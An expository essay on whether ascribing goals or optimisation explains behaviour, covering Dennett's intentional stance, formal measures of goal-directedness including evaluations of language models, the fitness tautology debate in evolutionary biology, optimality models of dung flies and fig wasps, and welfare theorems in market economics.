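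To distinguish the two rules, someone has to move the food. If they move it to exit C and the animal follows, "goes to exit A" fails. We could replace it with "goes to exit A until trial 100 and then to exit C", which takes about 8 more bits to specify the trial and the new exit. At 13 bits, this rule is still shorter than the rule about food, which takes 20. But if the food moves three times and the animal always follows, the list of exits and trials grows to about 29 bits, while the rule about food still takes 20. We could also have used the rule about food to predict, before each move, where the animal would go, whereas we could add each new exit and trial to the other rule only afterwards.

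In a language without a short word for food, stating the goal would take more than 20 bits. The difference between languages is at most the length of a fixed set of instructions for translating between them, so it matters less as the record gets longer. With a short record, though, the choice of language can determine whether the goal saves more bits than it takes to state.

Yudkowsky expects goals to be useful when we can disturb a system so much that we can no longer predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The goal then lets us predict the outcome without describing every detour, whereas a mechanical description would have to cover them all. If someone blocks corridors in the maze at random, for example, it may be hard to predict the animal's turns but easy to predict which exit it will use. Flint based his definition on this kind of recovery from disturbance,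 and here it helps us make predictions.

### The intentional stance

Yudkowsky describes his test as a criterion for when to take the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as its maker intended. A person playing a chess computer could in principle predict its moves by calculating its voltages or studying its program, but it is usually far easier to assume that it wants to win and look for its best move. If the computer is in check and only one move avoids immediate defeat, the player can predict that move without seeing the code.

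Dennett argues that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He considers a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description fits the lectern's behaviour perfectly but gives us no new prediction, because we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was.

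Because the test concerns usefulness, its result seems to depend on who applies it. Yudkowsky accepts this, and thinks that a powerful enough mind might not need the intentional stance towards humans, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. Dennett discussed a similar case in *True Believers* (1981), where Martians with superhuman powers of calculation predict every movement of a stockbroker who telephones to buy shares. He argued that they would still miss something if they didn't notice that many different finger movements and words, or even a different broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

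Dennett's argument is strong because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. In principle, the Martians could calculate the result of each alternative, one at a time, but they would lack the generalisation that covers all of them. On Woodward's account, that generalisation explains the effect on the market. But the generalisation in this example is about what counts as an order to buy shares. It doesn't show that the broker wanted to buy them, since a clerk following instructions could have made the same call.

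### Agents and devices

Two formal methods turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways to describe the same behaviour, either as a "device" that maps inputs to outputs or as an "agent" that optimises some function. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that the system is an agent. They illustrate the method with the paths of an object moving around a small grid. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* adds that this method favours utility functions with short descriptions, and assumes that an agent usually picks the best action but sometimes acts at random.

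The maze shows roughly how such a comparison works. If each extra bit of description halves a rule's initial probability, the 15-bit difference between the two rules makes "goes to exit A" 32,768 times as likely as "goes to the food". This ratio doesn't change while the food stays at A, because both rules predict the same exit. Then someone moves the food to B, then C, then D, and the animal goes to it each time. If each rule gives its predicted exit a 95% probability and splits the remaining 5% equally among the other three, each of these results is 57 times as likely under the food rule. The three results together multiply the odds by about 185,000, so the food rule is now about six times as likely as the exit A rule.

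A device can also take the position of the food as an input. A table that lists one exit for each of the four positions needs only 8 bits for its entries, and it predicts the same choices as "goes to the food". In a maze this simple, calling the animal an agent has no advantage over using the table.

The goal becomes more useful as the number of situations grows. If the maze has ten doors that can each be open or shut, there are 1,024 layouts and 4,096 combinations of layout and food position. A table listing which of four opening moves the animal makes in each combination would take 8,192 bits, and filling in any entry would require observing that combination or knowing how the animal chooses. The description "takes the shortest open route to the food" covers all of them. Someone who has watched the animal in fifty layouts can use it to predict the opening move in the fifty-first, and that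 prediction could be wrong.

### The mouse and the cheese

The second method is maximum entropy goal-directedness, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In its simplest example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The measure depends on how much better the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts its movements than random guessing does.

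Wanting cheese doesn't by itself imply how often the mouse will succeed, so the method considers every level of competence. For each level, it takes the policy that is as random as possible while still getting that much cheese. Here the policies have the form

π(d) = exp(β u(d)) ÷ Σ exp(β u(d′)), summing over the available moves d′

where u(d) is the utility of a move and β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best fit for this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives an 80% chance of going the right way. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Under random guessing it is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness, and a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

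A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese, since it finds the cheese only half the time. But if the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69. This is the same problem as with exit A, and the solution is again to vary where the food is. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The measure shows how strongly behaviour depends on the cheese, and the sign of β shows whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

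The measure also shows that behaviour gives only weak evidence of a goal that is easy to achieve. One experiment used a 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. The researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each region. The score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more policies would have done well. When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its movements better.

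An observer in that experiment who didn't know the real goal would probably infer one that was too narrow, covering only the nearest goal squares. The observer's predictions would be correct until someone blocked the way to those squares. The agent would then head for the other goal squares.

The same paper proves that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through intermediate variables, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, if the mouse can get the cheese only by standing beside it, its movements are at least as good evidence that it wants to stand in that spot as that it wants the cheese. An observer therefore needn't wait for a distant result to find evidence of a goal, but a high score doesn't identify the final goal. To do that, one would have to move the cheese and see whether the mouse still went to the old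 spot.

The paper acknowledges that computing the score requires running different policies in the system's surroundings, so a record of behaviour isn't enough. The score also applies only to the conditions tested, and an inferred goal that fits those conditions may fail in others. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would also be uninformative, because the text is the model's own action and Shah's function would always fit it.

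### Goals given to language models

With language models, researchers can specify a goal in the prompt and measure how far the model pursues it. A model may still fail because it lacks the ability, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

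GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

where each result is an average. A score of 0 is no better than acting at random, and 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. Two blocks chosen at random add up to 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres if it tries, but its towers average only 15.9. It scores 0.5, because its towers beat the random average by 0.9 centimetres when they could have beaten it by 1.8.

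To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. The simulation amounts to a held-out prediction of how a fully goal-directed model would do, because it uses behaviour in one task to forecast results in another.

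They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced. Most fell short of the prediction. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what its abilities allowed.

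The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which involved gathering information, thinking through arrangements, carrying out a plan, and doing all three together. The order was similar, except for the Gemini models, in a separate test where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. A model's score on one task therefore gives some indication of its rank on another. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say it would take hundreds of tasks in many domains to establish the measure's predictive power.

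A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, and these aims conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model whose goal was a fairly tall tower for little effort might be pursuing that goal perfectly. One could test this explanation by varying the effort each measurement takes and checking whether the model measures more when measuring takes less effort. Without such a test, a goal of saving effort could explain any poor result, as Tyler's constraints did in the thread on markets.

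Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, varied the surroundings more systematically. They had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, moving one square at a time with the whole grid in view. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. A habit such as drifting to the bottom right would have made its performance differ between these versions, so the goal of reaching the square predicts the model's moves better than such a habit does.

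They then added objects that the goal should make relevant or irrelevant. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, there were two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key, but with about a hundred runs of each kind this difference could easily be due to chance.

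"Heads for the goal square" doesn't predict the detours. After seeing the results, one could change the inferred goal to "reach the goal square, and collect keys on the way", which describes them better. Arghal and colleagues concluded that behavioural tests weren't enough and also examined the model's internal activity. But the revised goal does make a new prediction about behaviour. If the only key lies down a dead end, away from every route to the goal, the model should sometimes fetch it.

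## Does fitness explain what natural selection produces?

Biologists often explain a trait by pointing out that it made an organism's ancestors fitter. Hares have good hearing, for example, because hares that heard foxes coming were fitter than hares that didn't. Whether this explains anything depends on what "fitter" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, opponents of the theory of natural selection have long complained that its supporters define fitness by rates of reproduction. If they do, Herbert Spencer's 1864 phrase "survival of the fittest" means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring are the ones that leave the most offspring.

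Some biologists have defined fitness in ways that invite the charge of tautology. C. H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". The philosopher Karl Popper at first dismissed natural selection as unfalsifiable, but later accepted it as a respectable but untestable principle for organising research.

The explanation of the hare's ears isn't obviously empty, because good hearing isn't the same thing as having many offspring. The charge of emptiness applies to the claim that fitter hares have more offspring.

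### Counting this year's births or last year's

Suppose a population has 500 organisms of type A and 500 of type B. They reproduce once, without mating, and then die, and all their offspring are of the parent's type. The As leave 550 offspring and the Bs leave 500, so a biologist assigns them fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.05. In the next generation, the As make up 550 of the 1,050 organisms, or about 52.4%. If each type keeps the same fitness, the mean rises to about 1.0524.

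Frank (1995) sets out the general equation behind this increase:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here w is fitness, z is any measurable trait that offspring inherit exactly, a bar marks an average, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait over one generation. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if organisms with more of the trait tend to be fitter. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is just the variance in fitness, V, so

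Δw̄ = V ÷ w̄

Each organism's fitness is 0.05 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. Dividing this by the mean, 1.05, gives about 0.0024, which is the increase in mean fitness from 1.05 to 1.0524.

If the biologist obtained the two fitnesses by counting these same 1,050 offspring, the calculation is only arithmetic, and only a counting error could make it wrong. It would give the same result if the As had done better because a flood happened to drown some of the Bs.

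The biologist can instead use this generation's figures to predict later generations. If the fitnesses stay at 1.1 and 1.0, the As will make up about 54.8% of the population after two generations, 72% after ten and 95% after thirty. A commenter in the 2011 thread on markets defended fitness on the grounds that it allows this kind of prediction. Here it works better than assuming that the As will gain 2.4 percentage points in every generation, as they did in this one, which would give them a share of 121% after thirty.

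The biologist's forecast could easily fail. If the number of offspring varies at random, with a variance about equal to its mean, two equally fit types of this size will differ by fifty or more offspring about one time in eight. The As may therefore have been lucky, in which case they have no advantage in later generations.

### The twin struck by lightning

Defining fitness as the number of offspring also gives odd results for individuals. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven described identical twins standing in a forest. Lightning kills one of them, and the other survives and has children. By this definition the survivor was fitter, although the twins were alike in every way that could have helped them to survive. *Fitness as a Function* treats twins like these as a test for accounts of fitness.

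Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) proposed that fitness is a propensity, a probabilistic tendency to survive and reproduce in a given environment. An organism can have a tendency to leave many offspring but die without any, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. On this account, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. Grant Ramsey, in *Much Ado About 'N'othing* (forthcoming), illustrates Brandon's original measure with a wildebeest that has probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 of leaving zero, one, two and three offspring. Its fitness is the expected number of offspring, 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, however many it actually has.

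The principle that fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring is still more or less true by definition. But the claim that the As left more offspring because they were fitter can now be false, since they might have been lucky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober holds that the principle can help explain what happens in evolution even if it is a necessary truth.

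*Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves, and at best points to an explanation. A propensity to leave offspring looks much like opium's power to cause sleep. Citing that propensity rules out lightning as the explanation, but it doesn't identify what makes the As do better.

Supporters of the account also have to specify which propensity they mean. A bird that hatches more chicks may raise fewer, because there isn't enough food for all of them. Sober (2001), in *Two Faces of Fitness*, asks why anyone should measure fitness over a single generation.

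Two types can have the same expected number of offspring in every generation and still fare very differently in the long run. Suppose every A leaves two offspring each year, while every B leaves one in a bad year and three in a good year, and good and bad years are equally common. After ten years, a single A would have 1,024 living descendants, while a single B would have only 243 if five of the years were good and five bad. If good and bad years come at random, the Bs end up behind in about 83% of cases. The expected number of Bs is still 1,024, but only because rare runs of good years produce so many of them, such as 59,049 after ten good years in a row.

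Brandon dealt with such cases by subtracting a function of the variance from the expected number of offspring. He thought biologists could specify the function only after working out the details of each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they may never finish the list of further corrections, because organisms keep evolving new ways to outdo one another. If a biologist chooses the function after seeing which type won, the claim that the fitter type won becomes a tautology again.

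Charles Pence and Ramsey (2013) proposed a formula that leaves no such blank. For each possible line of descendants ω, let Pr(ω) be its probability and φ(ω, t) its size after t generations. Written as a sum, fitness is

F = exp( lim (1/t) Σ Pr(ω) ln φ(ω, t) ), as t grows without limit

The logarithm reduces the weight of rare runs of luck. In the example, F is 2 for the As and √3, or about 1.73, for the Bs. The formula gives a definite value only under certain conditions, including that the population's size doesn't change chaotically.

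### Shade and luck

A biologist can have a precise definition of fitness and still not know how fit a type is. Suppose past counts suggest that two types have fitnesses in the ratio 7:3, but in the next generation they leave equal numbers of offspring. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the second type lucky, which biologists call drift. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, earlier counts can't settle this, because luck may have affected them too. The biologist needs evidence about fitness that doesn't come from counting offspring.

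One source of such evidence is "ecological fitness", meaning how well an organism's traits help it solve the problems in its environment. Philosophers have mostly avoided defining fitness this way, since nobody can list all these problems or measure how well an organism solves them overall. But testing one particular difference doesn't require a complete list.

Suppose the As and Bs are plants of the same species, and only the As tolerate shade. A botanist could measure how fast each type grows under trees before either produces seed, and then fell the trees on randomly chosen plots. If the As lose their advantage on those plots and keep it elsewhere, shade tolerance explains the advantage better than luck does. Nobody could have predicted from the figures 1.1 and 1.0 that felling trees would matter.

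### What Fisher's theorem implies

In 1930 the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he compared to the second law of thermodynamics. In the familiar version of the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, but Frank notes that this isn't what Fisher meant. The familiar version resembles the equation for the As and Bs, and it seems to guarantee that selection always makes populations fitter.

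Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, blamed Fisher's obscure writing for forty years of confusion. Other geneticists had managed to prove the theorem only under special conditions, because they thought it was about the total change in mean fitness. Price argued that it concerns only one part of that change. If M is the mean fitness of a population, then

dM = dM(selection) + dM(environment)

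and the theorem is

dM(selection)/dt = W

To calculate the first part, we let gene frequencies change but hold each gene's average effect on fitness constant. The result is W, the additive genetic variance, which is the part of the variance in fitness predictable by adding up these effects. A variance can't be negative, so the contribution of selection can't be negative. Fisher counted everything else as a change in the environment, including weather, crowding, other species, and effects that depend on how genes combine.

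According to Price, selection always tends to make a species fitter for the conditions of an instant ago, but those conditions keep changing. He therefore thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise. Fisher, who measured fitness as a rate of population growth, knew that mean fitness had to stay close to zero most of the time, because otherwise a species would die out or overrun the earth.

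Selection itself can make the environment worse, as it does in a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose organisms meet in random pairs, and each would leave two offspring without help. A cooperator gives up one offspring so that its partner can have two more, while a defector gives up nothing. Two cooperators leave three offspring each, and two defectors leave two each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator leaves one and the defector leaves four.

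If 90% of the population cooperate, cooperators leave 2.8 offspring on average and defectors 3.8, so the population mean is 2.9. In the next generation, the cooperators' share falls to 0.9 × 2.8 ÷ 2.9, or about 86.9%, and the mean falls to about 2.87. As the cooperators die out, the mean approaches 2.

Price's division still applies here. If fitness had stayed at 2.8 for cooperators and 3.8 for defectors, the larger share of defectors would have raised mean fitness by 0.031, which is the variance (0.09) divided by the old mean (2.9). But every organism now meets fewer cooperators, which reduces its expected offspring by 0.062. Fisher would have counted this loss as a change in the environment. Price concluded that the theorem was correct but less important than Fisher had thought, and he hoped that someone would find a deeper one about fitness measured by a fixed standard.

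The biologist Alan Grafen has defended a different sense in which selection leads to maximisation. His "formal Darwinism" project links equations for changes in gene frequencies to an optimisation problem that each organism can be said to face. Under his assumptions, if every organism is doing as well as it can, selection has nothing left to change. The quantity being maximised then belongs to each individual and can differ greatly from the population's mean fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each defector does better than it would by cooperating, even though all would do better if all cooperated.

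In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha argues that biologists can reasonably treat an organism as an agent with a goal if its traits work together towards that goal. He finds much less reason to treat natural selection itself as an agent that chooses the best available type. Even if natural selection is an optimisation process, it does not, in general, move populations towards higher mean fitness.

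### Dung flies

Biologists who study behaviour usually use a narrower objective than mean fitness. In an optimality model, they choose a trait, a measure of success and some constraints. They then calculate which value of the trait would be most successful and compare it with the value they find in nature.

Geoff Parker began studying yellow dung flies, which mate around fresh cowpats, in the 1960s. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) describes this research as one of the first quantitative demonstrations of the costs and benefits of reproductive behaviour. A male that mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds fewer eggs than the last and takes time he could spend looking for another female.

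Suppose, using made-up figures, that 20 minutes of mating fertilises 60% of a female's eggs, 40 minutes 80%, and 80 minutes 90%. If finding and guarding each female takes another 100 minutes, the male averages 0.50%, 0.57% and 0.50% of a clutch per minute respectively, so 40 minutes is the best of the three. If finding and guarding takes 300 minutes instead, 80 minutes is slightly better than 40.

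From the rate of fertilisation and the time between matings, both measured in real flies, the model predicted that matings would last about 40 minutes. The observed average was 36 minutes. This was a held-out prediction because the length of real matings wasn't an input.

The same reasoning applies to animals that feed in scattered patches, where experimenters can change the travelling time. In 1977 R. A. Cowie did this with great tits, and the birds stayed longer in each patch when the patches were further apart, as the model implies. Guinea pigs and armadillos followed the same pattern in other experiments, but stayed in each patch longer than predicted.

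A later version of the dung-fly model wrongly predicted that a male should mate for about 42 minutes with a female that has mated before, but for only 11 minutes with a virgin, because he fertilises her eggs much faster. Males spent about as long with both. One explanation is that they can't tell the two apart, in which case the best they can do is to mate for 41.5 minutes every time. Treating virgins like other females would reduce their fitness only slightly, since only about 3% of the females arriving at the droppings were virgins. Another possibility is that males don't control how long they mate with virgins. An experimenter could check the first explanation by testing whether males ever behave differently towards virgins.

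### Fig wasps

In 1967 W. D. Hamilton published a theory of sex ratios for animals whose sons compete with one another for mates. Female fig wasps crawl into a fig to lay their eggs, and their offspring mate inside it before the young females leave. If only one mother has used the fig, her sons compete only with their brothers, so she needs just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. If n mothers each lay the same number of eggs, Hamilton's basic formula for the best proportion of sons is

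(n − 1) ÷ 2n

This gives 25% for two mothers, 33% for three and 45% for ten.

We can check the figure for two mothers by scoring each on her daughters plus the females that her sons mate with. If both have 25 sons and 75 daughters, each scores 75 + 75 = 150, and neither can do better by changing. A mother who switched to 50 sons and 50 daughters would score 50 plus two-thirds of 125, or about 133, and one who switched to 10 sons and 90 daughters would score about 137.

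The two mothers could do better by changing together. If both had only 10 sons, each would score 180, but either could then raise her own score to about 193 by having 25 instead. The model would predict the wrong sex ratio if biologists assumed that selection maximises the mothers' joint success.

Inbreeding makes female wasps more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, and a refined formula that allows for this predicts about 21% sons for two mothers. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, found strong evidence that the proportion of sons was lower with more inbreeding and more competition between male relatives, as predicted. But the proportion was consistently lower than earlier models had predicted.

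Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*. Having more daughters than sons greatly increases the wasps' fitness, and the bias weakens as more mothers share a fig. Mothers who share a fig still typically have too many daughters, perhaps partly because they gain comparatively little from adjusting the ratio precisely. In the example, a mother with 15 sons instead of 25 would score 145 instead of 150. Pentz (2020) points out more generally that selection has only finite strength, so organisms don't respond optimally to every environment they meet.

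### Stories told afterwards

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many biologists of assuming that almost every trait is an adaptation. They complained that when one story about a trait's usefulness failed, biologists looked for another, and that biologists accepted stories merely because they were plausible. Gould and Lewontin compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. These tapering spaces are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on arches, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architects had designed the spaces for the mosaics.

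Maynard Smith, a leading user of optimality models, had already taken similar criticisms seriously. In a 1978 review, he wrote that Lewontin's most damaging objection was that the models' hypotheses are difficult to test.

The charge is fair when a story accounts only for the trait that prompted it. A biologist who replaces "hares have long ears to hear foxes" with "hares have long ears to keep cool" may have learned nothing. On Larry Wright's account, neither hearing foxes nor keeping cool would be the ears' function unless it helped to explain why hares have them. But the second story implies that hares in hot places should have longer ears, which biologists can check. The dung-fly model is even less open to the charge, because matings of five minutes or three hours would have contradicted it.

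Successes like this may not be typical. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, note that modellers often choose traits, such as feeding behaviour and sex ratios, that they think matter so clearly for evolutionary success that selection must produce a stable result. A good prediction of mating times is therefore weak evidence that selection shaped other traits, such as the human chin.

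### A cause or a summary

Biologists can use fitness to predict how a trait will spread without agreeing that fitness causes the spread. In 2002 the philosophers Mohan Matthen and André Ariew distinguished the everyday idea of being well suited to an environment from the numbers biologists use to predict how common a trait will become. They argued that these numbers measure evolutionary change but don't cause it. Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew defended a related view the same year.

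Statisticalists think natural selection is the overall pattern of births and deaths, which have individual causes such as a fox catching a hare or a drought killing seedlings. On their view, selection doesn't cause these events, just as a town's death rate doesn't kill anybody. Causalists think that selection or fitness does cause evolution. In *Matthen and Ariew's obituary for fitness*, Rosenberg and Bouchard defended fitness against statisticalism. Some causalists, such as Roberta Millstein, think selection is a cause that acts at the level of whole populations, while others think the causes are differences between individuals.

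Statisticalists base one of their arguments on work the biologist John Gillespie published in the 1970s. Suppose a population consists of one A, which always leaves two offspring, and one B, which leaves one or three with equal probability. Both have an expected number of two, but Bs will make up either a third or three-fifths of the next generation, an average of 46.7%. In a population of a hundred As and a hundred Bs, where each B's number of offspring is independent, the average is about 49.97%. Ariew and Zachary Ernst argued in 2009 that population size isn't a causal property of any individual, so if population size affects whether a trait spreads, the propensities of individuals can't be the whole explanation.

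Ramsey replies that this argument confuses numbers with shares. B's expected number of offspring is two, whatever the population size. The Bs' average share falls below half because an extra offspring also increases the total, so it raises their share by less than having one fewer lowers it. He compares B to a glass tumbler, whose fragility doesn't depend on how much broken glass already exists, although its shards' share of all broken glass does.

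This is a good answer about population size, but Ramsey's claim that variance in the number of offspring doesn't affect fitness is less convincing. When all the Bs have good and bad years together, leaving three offspring in good years and one in bad years, their growth depends on the geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 3, which is about 1.73. Ramsey therefore thinks it unfair to compare them with a type that always leaves two offspring. For Ramsey, the fair comparison is between the type that always leaves two and a type that leaves one or four, because the square root of 1 × 4 is 2. These two types do grow equally fast, but the second has an expected number of 2.5 offspring, so the expected number doesn't predict growth in such cases. If we hold the expected number at two, making good years better and bad years worse does slow a type's growth.

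Ramsey acknowledges that statisticalists have other arguments, so his reply doesn't settle the dispute. Woodward's idea of an intervention offers another way to approach it. Ramsey describes salamander species with several distinct forms. Birds get used to looking for the forms they have met most often, so they find common forms more easily. If a biologist released many salamanders of a rare form, birds should start to find that form more easily, and each of its members should leave fewer offspring. The frequency of a form would then affect which salamanders live and die.

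A statisticalist can accept all this and reply that the birds are the cause, not the salamanders' fitness. Changing that fitness does require changing the birds, the salamanders or their surroundings. But changing the temperature of a gas also requires changing the motion of its molecules, and few people conclude that temperature never causes anything. The As will spread at the same rate whether their fitness of 1.1 comes from shade tolerance or from larger seeds, as long as it stays at 1.1.

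## Do markets optimise, and does saying so explain what they do?

Natural selection doesn't generally maximise a population's mean fitness, but according to the first welfare theorem in economics, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. This means that no other possible allocation of goods would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In a competitive equilibrium, people choose the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford, firms maximise profit, and supply equals demand for every good.

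The theorem assumes that nobody is large enough to influence prices and that everyone knows what they are buying. It also assumes that people always want a little more of something, and that everything they care about has a price, so it does not cover unpriced harms such as smoke drifting into a neighbour's garden.

The proof is short if people only trade goods they already own. Suppose a different allocation of the same goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than she has, or she would have bought it. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than they have, because they could then have bought it plus something extra and been better off. Together, the new bundles would cost more than everyone's combined wealth. But that wealth is the value of the goods they own, and the new allocation contains the same goods, so this is impossible.

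The theorem doesn't imply that an equilibrium exists, or that trading would lead to one.

### Weights read off the equilibrium

An allocation in which Ben owns everything is also Pareto efficient, as long as he would miss anything he gave away. Efficiency therefore doesn't single out one allocation as best, as an objective function usually would. In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that, with suitably well-behaved utility functions, an equilibrium does maximise a single quantity, a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

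W = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Suppose Ann owns 8 loaves of bread, and Ben owns 4 loaves and 12 bottles of wine. Each has the utility function ln b + ln w, where b is loaves and w is bottles, so each spends half their wealth on bread and half on wine. In equilibrium a bottle costs one loaf. Ann ends up with 4 loaves and 4 bottles, and Ben with 8 of each. This allocation maximises W if Ann's weight is 1/3 and Ben's is 2/3.

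Those weights are their shares of the total wealth. If 6 of Ann's loaves go mouldy before they trade, a bottle now costs half a loaf and her share falls from 1/3 to 1/6. She gets 1 loaf and 2 bottles, and the market now maximises a sum in which her weight is 1/6. An observer who kept the old weights would have expected her to get a third of everything, which is 2 loaves and 4 bottles.

The old objective therefore fails to predict the held-out result. The observer could search for new weights, but the right ones are those that give both people exactly what they can pay for. That condition is part of the definition of equilibrium, so the weighted sum is a way to calculate the equilibrium rather than an independent explanation of it.

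### Consistent shoppers, inconsistent totals

Even if everyone in a market optimises, the market as a whole need not behave like one large optimiser. For example, suppose one shopper buys only apples and another buys only pears. When an apple costs £1 and a pear £2, the first has £2 to spend and the second £8, so together they buy two apples and four pears. Later the two prices swap, and so do the shoppers' budgets, so together they buy four apples and two pears.

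Each shopper's choices are consistent. But both times, they spend £10 together when the combined basket they bought the other time would have cost £8. Their joint purchases therefore fail the revealed-preference test for a single shopper. The purchases changed because the money moved from the person who likes pears to the one who likes apples, while both people's tastes stayed the same.

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that individual optimisation implies little about total demand. The excess demand for a good is the amount people want minus the amount they have. Their result covers any continuous rule that gives the excess demand for every good at each set of prices, provided that the rule depends only on relative prices and the total value of the excess demands is zero, as it must be when people spend exactly what they have. For any such rule,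 there is a population of utility maximisers, with no more people than goods, that would follow it as long as no price gets too close to zero.

Total demand for a good could therefore rise with its price, and there could be several equilibria. Herbert Scarf had already described a three-good economy in 1960 in which raising the prices of scarce goods and lowering those of plentiful ones makes prices cycle forever. But the results depend on freedom to choose people's tastes and possessions. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that if economists also observe individual incomes, market data can contradict the assumption that everyone optimises.

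### Three buyers and three sellers

The objective is easier to state in a market for one good where everyone values an extra pound equally. Suppose three buyers value an item at £10, £8 and £6, and three sellers can each supply one, at costs of £3, £5 and £7. A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines only how the two traders split that gain.

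The total gain is largest, at £10, when the buyers at £10 and £8 buy from the sellers at £3 and £5. Any price between £6 and £7 produces this result if everyone acts separately. At £6.50, for instance, the third buyer doesn't want to buy and the third seller doesn't want to sell.

If the buyer at £10 meets the seller at £7, the buyer at £8 meets the seller at £5, and the buyer at £6 meets the seller at £3, all three pairs can trade. Each pair gains £3, for a total of £9. This beats the competitive result on number of trades and on equality between the pairs, but it isn't Pareto efficient. If each pair splits its gain equally, everyone makes £1.50. Making only the two best trades would gain £10, enough to give all six people £1.50 and have £1 left over.

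The traders will do almost as well however they meet, even at random, if they refuse to trade at a loss and carry on until nobody else can trade. The buyer at £6 and the seller at £7 are the only pair who can't trade without a loss. Either these two are left over and the gain is £10, or everyone trades and the gain is the total value of £24 minus the total cost of £15, which is £9. This market will therefore always achieve at least 90% of the maximum gain.

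### Random bidders

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of a market's efficiency comes from its traders. They used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Vernon Smith had found in 1962 that people in such auctions quickly achieve nearly the largest possible gain without knowing one another's values. The experimenter assigns the values and costs beforehand, so nobody needs to infer the objective from the result.

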